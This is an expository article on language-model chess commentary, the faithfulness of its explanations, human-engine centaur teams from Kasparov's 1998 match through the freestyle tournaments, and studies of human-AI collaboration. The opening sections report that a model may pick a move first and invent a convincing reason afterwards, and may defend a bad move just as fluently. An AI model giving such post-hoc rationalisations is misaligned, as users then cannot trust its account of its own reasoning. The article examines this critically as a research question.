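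In a set of 50 puzzles, the model Llama-3.3-70B found the move 4.7 per cent of the time from the position alone and 7.3 per cent when it also had the explanation with the move's name removed, a difference that could be due to chance. It found the move 68 per cent of the time when the explanation named it. The small gain from the explanation without the name is only weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, because Llama often failed to give a usable answer and may have missed clues that a stronger player would have seen. A high score would not have proved faithfulness either, since a model can choose a move first and invent a convincing reason afterwards.

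Explanations that used familiar chess terms were more specific, but their moves were not much better. In pawn endings, another model could identify the move from 54.8 per cent of explanations that mentioned an expected idea, such as a passed pawn, and from 25.9 per cent of those that did not. The moves were correct in 14.0 and 11.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) claims "faithful, grounded explanations" for a small model called C1 and reports an accuracy of 48.1 per cent. Even high accuracy would not show that the explanations are faithful, because an answer can be right for a reason that the explanation doesn't give.

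Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might simply copy Leela's move and attach a reason to it. They tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal strength, and it chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 per cent of them. Simple copying is therefore unlikely, but QUEEN's comments often explain a move Leela would not have played. The test also does not show that the comments describe how QUEEN chose its moves.

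### How rarely researchers test explanations

Such tests are uncommon. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (September 2026), Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped research on chess and reasoning published from 2023 to 2026. They searched two large databases and their own collection, counted different versions of the same work as one study, and were left with 84 core studies.

They labelled each study by who or what was playing, which of nine stages of reasoning it covered, and which of ten kinds of evaluation it used. A study could have several labels, but only for things it had directly investigated. For example, a paper that only described its program as "reasoning" did not get a label for planning.

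| What the study covered | Studies out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Choosing a move | 63 |
| Producing or evaluating explanations | 9 |
| Testing whether explanations are correct or useful | 6 |
| Testing whether explanations are faithful to the reasoning | 5 |

Ciancarini and Pareschi checked the labels against the full text or the best source available, but no second coder independently labelled the whole set, so they cannot say how often two people would have agreed. The counts are so small that a few different decisions would change them considerably. But even if Ciancarini and Pareschi had missed as many studies as they found, only 12 would have tested correctness or usefulness, and only 10 would have tested faithfulness.

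### What a player can safely take from a comment

A player can use the concrete claims in a comment after checking them on the board. For example, the player can check a claim that the bishop on e6 wins the queen by playing two more moves. A verdict that a move is a blunder is also fairly reliable when the language model has used a strong engine, though the player could get the same verdict directly from the engine.

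A player does best to treat the reason given for a move as a suggestion to test. The player can change the detail that the reason depends on, such as the position of Black's queen, and run the engine again. If the move is no longer good, the reason probably matters in the original position. If it is still good, the move has some other merit that the comment doesn't mention.

A language model's comment gives a player almost no help in judging when the engine is wrong, because the model can defend a bad move just as fluently. It may even do harm. When Parfenova gave a language model a short explanation from a different puzzle, the model ranked the correct move among its top three in 26 per cent of puzzles, down from 42 per cent. Parfenova did not run this test on people, but a plausible, irrelevant comment could also lead a player working with an engine to reject a good move.

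## Human and engine teams, 1998 to 2008

Players have competed with help from engines since June 1998, when Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a computer during a match in León, Spain. Eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed any kind of help. The engines of those years could beat most grandmasters but still made mistakes that a person could find, so a human partner had a real chance of improving the engine's play, but could also make it worse.

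### Kasparov's match in León

Kasparov called the new format Advanced Chess. Each player had an hour for the whole game and a PC running the chess software of his choice, and decided every move himself. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he wanted to create the highest level of chess ever played, with the computer guarding against tactical blunders while the player concentrated on strategy. In practice, the players had little time to consult the computer.

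The Independent reported that the match ended 3–3, with two wins each and two draws, and that Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

That is plausible, but ten games are too few to show it. Suppose that, with or without computers, Kasparov would win half his games against Topalov, draw 30 per cent and lose 20 per cent. He would still score three points or fewer in a six-game match about a quarter of the time.

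Skill with the computer also seemed to matter in the next year's match in León, where Anand beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov 5–1 on identical hardware. Speelman wrote in The Independent that he had never seen anyone operate the database program ChessBase as fast as Anand, whereas Karpov reportedly preferred to study games from printouts. But Speelman also considered Anand the stronger player by then, so the result doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

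### The freestyle tournaments

The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the eight later events, and the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele* (CSS) organised them on ChessBase's Playchess server. They were called freestyle tournaments because entrants could use any technical or human help, and they are unrelated to the game with shuffled pieces now sold under that name. Advanced Chess, by contrast, excluded human help, according to the rules quoted by Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in the events and reported on them.

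Anyone could enter, including people who let an engine play by itself. Entrants used nicknames and did not have to say who was on their team.

| Event | Winner | Who played under the name |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2005 | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs |
| 2nd, 2006 | Zor_champ | A team from the United Arab Emirates with the chess supercomputer Hydra |
| 3rd, 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, with two other titled players |
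| 4th, 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek |
| 5th, 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, a Danish club player with a degree in mathematics |
| 6th, 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both International Masters |
| 7th, 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams of England |
| 8th, 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio of Italy |

The usual time limit was 60 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. The second event allowed 45 minutes plus 5 seconds, and the organisers planned 90 minutes plus 30 seconds for the seventh.

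### How two amateurs won in 2005

About 50 teams from 20 countries played in the qualifier for the first event, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Nine went on to the main tournament, where titled players and the leading computer teams joined them. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated at this stage.

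ZackS came through the qualifier and won the final 2½–1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had engines and a colleague rated over 2600 to help him. Some people suspected that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, had helped ZackS. Kasparov denied this in ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

Cramton and Stephen described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Their American ratings were 1685 and 1381. They had three ordinary PCs and relied mainly on two engines, Fritz 8 and Shredder 8. For each move they usually picked at most three candidates, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then analysed different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

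They listed among their strengths extensive opening preparation and knowledge of how each engine evaluated certain types of position. They also claimed they could see past the engines' search horizon.

A person can help an engine find a refutation beyond its search depth by entering moves and having it search from the new position. Suppose an engine searches 16 half-moves ahead, but the reply that refutes its top-ranked move comes on the 20th, so the engine can't find it from the current position. If the person enters the first six half-moves, the refutation is only 14 half-moves away and the engine finds it. The person can then go back and reject the original move. IBM's team had done much the same with 45...Qe3 after game 2 in 1997.

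Knowing which line to enter is difficult. Two plausible moves at each of six turns lead to 64 positions. Examining each for 30 seconds would take 32 minutes, over half of the time for the game. Cramton and Stephen admitted that in very complex positions they often could not solve their problems in the time available.

### The decisive game against Dobrov

The first two games of the final were draws. For the third, ZackS switched to a different line against Dobrov's Sicilian Defence. Stephen had tested it in hundreds of games on the Playchess server, and the two men knew from a database that Dobrov usually played other versions of the Sicilian. Their move 16.f6 came from a recent correspondence game. By then they had more time on the clock than at the start, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

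ZackS had prepared 18.Qe3 but, after checking the position again, played 18.Qf4 because it kept Black's rook from g8. Almost all of their engines ranked 23.h3 first, but ZackS played 23.Qe3, reasoning that Black would have to move his queen to a worse square before he could advance his centre pawns. Black moved his queen, and ZackS then played 24.h3.

At around move 27, Fritz 8's evaluation still slightly favored Black. Stephen says that after Black's 34th move, almost any engine could find a forced win for White. Fritz's earlier evaluation may have been wrong, or Dobrov's team may have made a mistake in between, so the win doesn't prove that 23.Qe3 was better than 23.h3. The game does show how much ZackS gained from preparing beforehand, since they reached a difficult position for Black using almost none of their time.

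### Kasparov's conclusion

Kasparov said in 2010 that weak players with a machine and a "better process" had beaten a strong computer on its own in the tournament and, more remarkably, had beaten strong players with a machine and an inferior process. By process he meant the amateurs' skill in "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

He concluded that a weak player who handles engines well can, with their help, beat both a strong player who handles them badly and an even more powerful engine playing alone.

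A single tournament is weak support for either conclusion. Only one of the four games in the final was decisive, and some team had to win. If a grandmaster had won that game, few people would have drawn a lesson about process from the tournament. Kasparov also identified the better process only after seeing who had won, and "better process" doesn't explain the win if it means whatever the winners did.

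Later results show that the win was not just luck. According to Nickel's *Freestyle Chess*, ZackS challenged for first place in the final of the fifth event, and ChessBase reported that Cramton qualified for the final of the eighth under another name. Nickel (2007) published a rating list in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that covers 2,445 freestyle games and ranks 118 entrants with at least 15 games each.

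| Entrant | Freestyle rating | Games | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vvarkey (Rybka playing alone in the second event) | 2754 | 15 | 1 |
| Rajlich | 2740 | 62 | 2 |
| Mission Control (Rybka alone on 32 processors) | 2716 | 17 | 4 |
| ZackS | 2616 | 65 | 33 |
| Tony Kosten, an English grandmaster | 2560 | 24 | 54 |

These ratings support the claim about strong players. ZackS were rated 56 points above a grandmaster they would have had almost no chance of beating without engines, which gives them an expected score of 0.58 against him. But the Rajlich team was rated 124 points above ZackS, which gives it an expected score of 0.67 against them. That team combined strong players with the engine's own programmer, so chess skill may still have helped when a team also had good methods.

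The claim about engines playing alone is less well supported, since two of the top four entrants had let Rybka play without human help. However, both had played few games, and entrants with few games tend to be more likely to reach the top of such a list by luck. ZackS's rating also covers games played by different methods. In one game of the second event, Stephen simply let Shredder play with an opening book he had prepared, according to ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*.

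### When engines played alone

In the second event, which had a shorter time limit, Vvarkey scored 7½ out of 8 in the main round, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Rajlich finished second with Rybka and that Rybka alone came third. The organisers then planned to restore the longer limit so that humans could play "a more constructive role". That change was sensible if a person's contribution depends on having time to steer the engine through several lines.

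The sixth event had the longer limit, and Mission Control still finished first among 112 entrants in its main tournament, but it came sixth in the ten-player final. The English IT expert Nick Carlin, playing as Flyingfatman with his team, beat Mission Control in the first round with 24.Bc7, which started an attack on Black's king. In the line Nickel gives, the attack works only because White can play 30.Qxf5 on the 13th half-move, giving up a rook for a knight. Mission Control did not find that move in time, and it resigned in a hopeless position two moves after 24.Bc7.

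Carlin had also chosen an opening line that took Mission Control out of its opening book, so his preparation deserves part of the credit. Human partners seem less important in other results from the same final. The International Master Dennis Breder, playing as Klosterfrau, let an engine play alone in seven of his nine games and shared second place, half a point behind the winner. He had a strong opening book and won one game on time in a drawish position.

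People made mistakes unrelated to judging chess moves. *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006) describes how an entrant called Campolungo released a piece on the wrong square with the mouse and turned an equal position into a lost one. Campolungo did it again three rounds later. Nickel thought the humans' positional ideas had decided the tournament more than the hardware had, but he blamed many of the errors on human failure.

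### Regan's comparison with engine-only events

Final standings are a poor measure of how well the teams chose their moves, because a lucky draw or a mouse slip can change them. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, checked the moves directly in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He collected 850 performances of at least 100 moves each from the eight events. A performance is one entrant's play in one tournament. For comparison, he took 425 performances from international computer tournaments of the same years and 424 from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against one another.

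Regan had Stockfish 4 analyse every position to a depth of 19 half-moves and calculated two main figures for each performance:

match rate = moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice / all moves

average error = sum of (value of Stockfish's choice − value of the move played) / all moves

He left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. He also calculated a version of the average error that gives less weight to errors in lopsided positions, where both players and engines tend to make larger ones.

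The two groups were almost equal in size, so if they had played equally well, about 50 of the top 100 performances would have been freestyle. Ranked by match rate, 85 of the top 100 were freestyle, including eight of the top ten. Ranked by average error, slightly fewer than half were freestyle.

The two measures can disagree because match rate ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose two players make ten moves each:

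| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that match Stockfish | 9 | 6 |
| Loss on the other moves | one move loses 1.00 | four moves lose 0.05 each |
| Match rate | 90% | 60% |
| Average error | 0.10 pawns | 0.02 pawns |

Player A agrees with Stockfish more often but loses five times as much. Freestyle teams may have been like Player A, usually choosing the move a strong engine would choose but sometimes making a serious mistake. Mouse slips and time trouble would cause such mistakes.

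Match rate measures similarity to Stockfish, which may differ from good play. A team that compares several engines and plays the move they agree on is likely to match another engine too, even when that move is no better than the alternatives. If two moves are equally strong, choosing the one that Stockfish ranks second lowers the match rate but does not increase the error. Regan's earlier version of the study, from 2010, had a more obvious problem, because he used Rybka 3 to check many teams that had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Switching to Stockfish 4 largely removed that bias, because only an ancestor of Stockfish existed in 2008.

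Average error depends on Stockfish's evaluations being right. Regan rarely let it think for more than 20 seconds a move, which was less time than the teams had. The measure could therefore penalize a team that found a deeper idea and played a better move than Stockfish's, and the team's match rate would suffer too. Regan argues that the analysis can still gauge the general quality of play, even if it misjudges individual moves. The comparison on error also disadvantaged the freestyle teams because the CEGT engines, which had two hours for their first 40 moves, did much better on this measure than engines in other events.

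Regan's results are encouraging for centaurs but don't show whether the humans helped, because his freestyle group covers all the entrants, including engines that played alone. Counting places in the top 100 also compares only the best performances, so it doesn't measure how the typical team did.

### Whether chess skill predicted success

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested more directly whether strong players make better partners for engines. They followed 112 players through 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017. The players had all competed in centaur events or in engine events, where people choose and adjust an engine but let it choose the moves. Because the same people also played ordinary chess, the researchers could compare how much their Elo ratings mattered in each format.

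In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In 905 centaur games, a higher rating had no clear effect on winning and slightly reduced losses. Krakowski and colleagues report a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, apparently for each rating point. If so, 183 points would lower the chance of losing by about two percentage points. In 122 engine games, the players' ratings had no clear effect on winning or losing.

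One reason is that engines removed most of the mistakes that normally separate strong players from weak ones. Players in centaur games made especially bad moves, as measured with Stockfish 10, at 16 per cent of the rate in ordinary games. Draws made up 39 per cent of ordinary games, 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of engine games.

The rating of a player's engine did not predict results either, but the player's earlier results in centaur events did. Krakowski and colleagues scored those earlier results, and a typical difference in this score (one standard deviation) raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. The effect remained after they accounted for the number of centaur games played. Some people therefore seem to have been consistently better at working with engines, as Kasparov's claim requires. This skill had no clear relation to their ordinary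 chess rating.

Krakowski and colleagues tested that last point by comparing each player with himself as his rating changed. Adult ratings often change little, so this is a poor test of whether a grandmaster makes a better centaur than a club player. The ratings may also understate a team's chess skill, because the named player could have a stronger friend helping, as Dobrov did. Both problems would make chess skill look less important than it was. But the results were similar for 2005 to 2008 alone, when many strong players still took part.

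Background information was found for 12 of the 20 tournament winners in the data. Ten of the 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average rating was 1994, below the level of most masters. The other eight winners may have had different backgrounds.

How the successful players used their engines remains unclear. Krakowski and colleagues searched extensively but found no source that explained exactly how people add value in engine tournaments, perhaps because players keep their settings secret. Past results can show who has the skill but not what it consists of, and tournament records don't separate the human's contribution from the engine's. Experiments with simulated teams can separate the two, because researchers control both partners.

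### Knowing where an engine is weak

Of the five senses of understanding, ZackS claimed the ability to judge reliability. They said they knew how each engine handled certain types of position and where its search was likely to stop too early, but they did not claim to know why an engine preferred a move. In the final against Dobrov, they gave a chess reason for 23.Qe3 and could overrule the engines without explaining the engines' preference for 23.h3.

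Players can also spot possible engine mistakes by comparing engines, even if they don't understand how the engines work. Suppose two engines each choose a bad move in 10 per cent of positions, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of them is wrong in 18 per cent of positions, and both are wrong in 1 per cent. By concentrating on the positions where the engines disagree, a team can check nearly all the mistakes while examining about a fifth of the moves. However, engines of the same period searched in similar ways, so they often made the same mistakes. When Fritz and Shredder agreed, ZackS still needed to know which kinds of position both handled badly.

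The evidence that Cramton and Stephen had this knowledge is mainly their own account and their results. Kasparov had been just as sure in 1997 that he knew how computers played, and he was wrong about 37.Be4. A fair test would have shown the pair a set of positions with the engines' choices and asked which choices would change after a much longer search. If they had done this better than a grandmaster who rarely used engines, their results would have been easier to attribute to judging the engines' reliability than to opening preparation.

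Such knowledge also goes out of date. ZackS had learned the habits of Fritz 8 and Shredder 8, but many freestyle teams soon switched to Rybka, and players had to study the new engine to learn when to distrust it.

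## When the weaker partner overrules the engine

A human overrules an engine by playing a move other than the one it ranks first. If the engine is strong and the human overrules it at the wrong moment, the team plays worse than the engine would have played alone, and a single bad move may be enough to undermine the engine's work. Whether overruling helps on balance depends on how often the human is right and on how much harm a wrong overrule does compared with the benefit of a correct one.

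### How often the human has to be right

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how demanding this can be. Suppose a correct overrule raises the team's expected score by 0.02 points and a wrong one lowers it by 0.10. If p is the share of overrules that are correct, the average change per overrule is:

change = p × 0.02 − (1 − p) × 0.10

The change is zero when p = 0.10/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 0.83, so the human must be right more than 83 per cent of the time to help the team. A human who is right 70 per cent of the time loses the team an average of 0.016 points per overrule, or 0.16 points over a game with ten overrules. For a team that would otherwise score 0.50, that is equivalent to losing about 115 rating points.

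The result is sensitive to the two amounts, which are also invented in the other rows here:

| Gain if correct | Loss if wrong | Break-even share | Ten overrules at 70% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | +0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 71% | −0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 83% | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 91% | −0.23 |

The lower rows are more realistic for a strong engine, because its moves leave little to improve. If the engine's move has an expected score of 0.74 and the best move has 0.76, the human can gain at most 0.02 by overruling it. But the position may contain moves that lose at once, and a human who picks one loses the full 0.74.

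Even a good judge of moves will struggle to be right in 83 per cent of the cases where they overrule the engine if engine mistakes are rare. Suppose the engine goes wrong in 2 per cent of positions. The human notices 80 per cent of these mistakes and always finds the better move, but also overrules 5 per cent of the engine's good moves. In 1,000 positions, the human would overrule the engine correctly 16 times and wrongly 49 times, and so be right only about a quarter of the time. To get above 83 per cent, the human could overrule no more than three of the 980 good moves.

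Some overrules are harmless because many positions have two or three moves of about equal strength, and the human can choose between them by taste. The break-even share applies only to overrules that change the expected score.

### A simulated team and its managers

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated both partners of a centaur. An older version of Maia, the network that imitates human players, stood in for a human rated 1900. Its partner was a Leela network of nearly the same strength, and neither network used search.

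The team played any move that Maia and Leela agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their two moves when they disagreed. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish 11, starting from 500 opening positions with each colour. Stockfish searched only one half-move ahead. Shoresh and Loewenstein were looking for synergy, where the team scores better than its best member would alone.

| Who decided when the partners disagreed | Score |
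|---|---|
| Always Maia (Maia playing alone) | 0.40 |
| Always Leela (Leela playing alone) | 0.35 |
| A random choice | between the two |
| Stockfish 14, searching one half-move | 0.48 |
| Stockfish 14, best result with deeper searches | 0.50 |
| A manager trained only on results | 0.54 |
| An approximate oracle | 0.80 |

The Stockfish managers rated each of the two moves and chose the higher-rated one. Searching 15 half-moves ahead, Stockfish 14 would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent if it had chosen its own moves, but as a manager it never got the team above 0.50.

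Some of that shortfall has a simple cause. The manager can't play a good move that neither partner suggests, and it has no say when both choose the same bad one. But the trained manager worked under the same restriction and did slightly better, although nobody had taught it chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained it in repeated rounds:

1. The team played games under the current manager, and the researchers recorded every position in which Maia and Leela disagreed.
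2. From each of these positions they played the game on twice, once with Maia's move and once with Leela's, leaving later disagreements to the current manager.
3. They used the results to train the next manager to pick the partner whose move had led to the better outcome.

This manager received the position but not the two moves. It learned which partner to rely on in which position, so it had understanding in one of the five senses, judging reliability, but it could not check or explain any move.

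The trained manager's lead over the Stockfish managers is less secure than its lead over Maia. Shoresh and Loewenstein report a difference of 2.95 standard errors, which appears to refer to the Stockfish manager that searched one half-move. Against the best Stockfish manager, the lead is 0.04 points, or about 1.9 standard errors by the same calculation. These results suggest that the trained manager did at least as well as a far stronger chess player.

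### What the trained manager had learned

If the manager chose between the engines by a few rules, a human could memorise them. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for such rules by comparing positions in which it chose Maia with those in which it chose Leela. The manager tended to choose Maia later in the game (after 50 half-moves on average, compared with 39 for Leela) and when the opponent had fewer legal moves (27 on average, compared with 33). These differences were small next to the variation between positions, and no single feature came close to predicting the choice.

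They then trained a second network to copy the manager using only 15 features of this kind, such as material, pawn structure and the king's freedom to move. With this network as manager, the team scored 0.47, clearly above Maia alone. But a simpler manager that could only add up the features with fixed weights chose the same partner every time, so the useful knowledge was in how the features combined.

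That is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn a rule such as "trust the engine in endgames". The ZackS team claimed this kind of knowledge, but their engines had hand-written evaluations with recognisable tendencies. A player might still learn through long practice when to trust a neural network, but nobody tested that here.

The manager learned some chess. Its network's attention was higher on pieces than on empty squares, and higher on pieces under attack than on others, though no one had shown it how pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a person who knew no chess would probably fail as a centaur. This goes further than their evidence, since a network's attention is only a rough guide to what the network uses. Their conclusion is compatible with the tournament records. Chess rating had no clear effect on winning centaur games in those records, but every player knew the game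 well.

### Why a strong judge can choose badly for a weak team

Stockfish scores a move on the assumption that both sides will play well afterwards, but the manager's team won't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that move A has an expected score of 0.90 if the team finds a difficult follow-up and 0.20 if it doesn't, while move B leads to a simple position worth 0.60 however the team continues. Stockfish would find the follow-up, so it rates A at 0.90 and picks it. If the team finds the follow-up only 30 per cent of the time, A is worth 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.41 to the team, so B is the better choice.

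Searching deeper doesn't correct this error and can make it worse, because a deeper search finds more follow-ups that the team would miss. Shoresh and Loewenstein call the error the "curse of knowledge", an economics term for experts' difficulty in allowing for what others don't know. They offer it as the probable explanation but did not test it separately. It fits the scores, which hardly rose as the Stockfish manager searched deeper.

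Players face the same problem when they follow an engine's advice and then have to continue alone. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players and should take the player's skill into account. A centaur can consult the engine again on the next move, so it faces this problem only if the human accepts the engine's first move and then overrules the second.

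### As the engine pulls ahead

The two partners in the first experiment were about equally strong, unlike any human and modern engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein therefore kept Maia unchanged and paired it with three successively stronger Leela networks. They also made the opponent stronger each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.50.

With the weakest of the three, the trained manager still improved on Leela, but by less than a Stockfish manager did. With the other two, neither manager produced any synergy. The Stockfish manager was probably still a better player than either partner, since it searched 15 half-moves ahead and the strongest opponent searched only 10. It could not find enough positions where Maia's move was worth playing.

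Only the oracle continued to gain. It played out both suggested moves against an exact copy of the opponent, with the stronger partner making the team's later moves, and then chose the move with the better result. It rarely picked the weaker partner's move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that even in a lopsided team, the weaker partner can contribute a few very valuable moves.

The oracle's scores overstate what a real manager could achieve, because the oracle knew in advance how the opponent would reply. If two equally good moves each win 40 per cent of the time and lose otherwise, a manager who can see both results beforehand will win whenever at least one of the moves wins, which is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 per cent of the time. Neither partner has contributed any special skill to that gain. So part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.80 could come from foresight that no human has, and so could part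 of the oracle's gain in the lopsided teams.

Still, a few moments plausibly matter much more than the rest. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) studied the reverse case, in which a strong engine chooses one move for a weak player. The average score was 0.705 when the moment was well chosen and 0.512 when it was random, compared with 0.515 without help. The stronger partner picked the moment in that case, whereas a human who overrules an engine has to recognise the right moment while being the weaker player.

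No human took part in Shoresh and Loewenstein's games. Maia matches human moves a little over half the time, but it cannot ask the engine to look again or try out a line. The managers could only choose between two finished suggestions, whereas the freestyle players steered their engines through positions before choosing. The experiment therefore tests a simple form of overruling, and real teams may do better with more elaborate methods. Leela also played without its search, so the results don't establish how strong an engine with search must be before a human stops helping it.

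### Engines trained to suit a weaker partner

The curse of knowledge suggests a different remedy, changing the engine so that a weaker partner can follow up its moves. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built three such engines. Each played alongside a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing team paired the same version of Maia with a small version of Leela that used search, whose strength they estimated at about 3050 Elo.

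They used two team formats. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two cannot consult. In "hand and brain", which is popular with grandmasters online, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The first engine, Tree, runs MCTS with Maia's policy and value network, so its search concentrates on moves that Maia would consider. The second, Expector, uses models of the other players to pick the move or piece type with the best average result. Suppose one move gives a winning chance of 0.80 if the strong partner plays next for the team and 0.40 if the weak one does, while another gives 0.70 and 0.66. If a coin toss decides who plays, the averages are 0.60 and 0.68, so Expector picks the second move. Hamade and colleagues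 made the third engine, Attuned, by retraining Leela's network on games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela and Maia | Hand and brain, against Leela and Maia | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.565 | 0.600 | 0.005 |
| Expector | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.140 (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.125 (tag-team version), 0.045 (hand-and-brain version) |
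| Maia itself | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0 |

All three engines beat Leela as partners but lost heavily to it when they played alone. They were weaker than Leela, and so closer to their partner's level, but that isn't enough to explain their success as partners, because a team with Maia in both roles did badly.

In the tag-team games, Expector played slightly worse moves than Leela, but its weak partner played better moves than Leela's weak partner did. Expector's own moves gave away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. Its partner gave away 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 given away by Leela's partner.

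Part of that gain came from setting problems for the weak player on the other side. When Hamade and colleagues rebuilt Expector to consider only the opponents' next move, it scored 0.625, while a version that considered only its own partner's next move scored 0.570. A centaur facing a strong engine that plays alone has no weak opponent to trick, so 0.570 is the better guide to what it could gain, though that score also comes from games with a weak player on each side.

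The engines also needed a good model of their partner. The Tree engine built for the 1100-rated Maia scored only 0.415 in the tag-team format when it was paired with a 1900-rated Maia, and Attuned fell to 0.375 in hand and brain. Hamade and colleagues suggest that these engines took risks to exploit weak play, which backfired when the other players were too good to make the expected mistakes. Expector and Attuned both scored 0.44 when their partner was a weakened Stockfish, which was as strong as the 1100-rated Maia but had a very different style.

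Results with imitations of real people were more encouraging. In tag-team games with 23 networks, each copying one Lichess player, Expector used the general Maia model closest in rating to that player. Its median score was 0.533, and it clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23 networks as partners. An engine might therefore suit a person without having studied that person's games, though again no people played. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he does something similar in hand-and-brain chess, where as the brain he often picks inferior moves that suit a weaker partner better.

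These engines make sense only when the weaker partner decides a large share of the moves, such as half in the tag-team format. A human who overrules the engine twice in a 40-move game would almost certainly do better with ordinary Leela, because it would play the other 38 moves better.

### How people use a stronger partner

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club players, rated from 400 to 2200, each play a full game of hand-and-brain chess with a 1500-rated Maia. On every turn, the player decided whether to name the piece type or choose the move. Players usually kept the same role. When they switched, the moves that followed were worse on average, though the switching may not have caused this, since players may switch when a position becomes difficult. Many players felt that naming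 the piece type gave them more control, so a wish for control also influenced how they divided the work.

People can also err by listening too little. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked tournament players to evaluate positions and let them revise their answers after advice from a stronger or a weaker player. The players ignored too much of the advice, and the weaker ones lost more by not taking good advice. The advice came from people, and players may defer more readily to an engine. But if the same habit carries over, the weakest players would lose the most by overruling the engine.

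Research on other tasks has found similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences between averages in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Human and AI teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever member was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was larger when the AI was the stronger member (−0.54), but teams gained when the human was stronger (+0.46). The human had the final say in over 95 per cent of the systems. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and again finds a gain over humans alone (0.53) and a loss against the better member (−0.35). Teams that split a task into separate parts did better, though the experiments differed in too many other ways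 to show that the split was the cause. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so its exact figures are less reliable than its agreement with the earlier analysis.

### The case for letting the human overrule

A weaker player may have reason to overrule a stronger one, since playing strength is an average over many positions and the stronger player can be wrong in one that the weaker player understands. Shoresh and Loewenstein point to collections of unusual chess problems that people can solve by reasoning but superhuman programs cannot. In Go, researchers trained a program that beat a superhuman network, and human players then easily beat the new program.

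A human may also have information that the engine's evaluation leaves out, as Praggnanandhaa did when he surprised his opponent in the Ruy Lopez. Such knowledge is worth less in a game between centaurs, because the opponent also has an engine and will usually find the right reply.

People can sometimes tell when to trust their own judgment over an AI's. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working alone identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy, and an AI did so with 73 per cent. People who could see the AI's answer reached 90 per cent. They must have kept many of their own correct answers and accepted the AI's answer in many cases where they would have been wrong.

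### The case against

In the same experiment, the AI was better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews. It was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, so people's changes to the AI's answers lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. This hypothesis matches the results from the simulated chess teams, where the managers' gain disappeared as Leela grew stronger. A grandmaster working with a modern engine is also the weaker partner, like the people judging hotel reviews.

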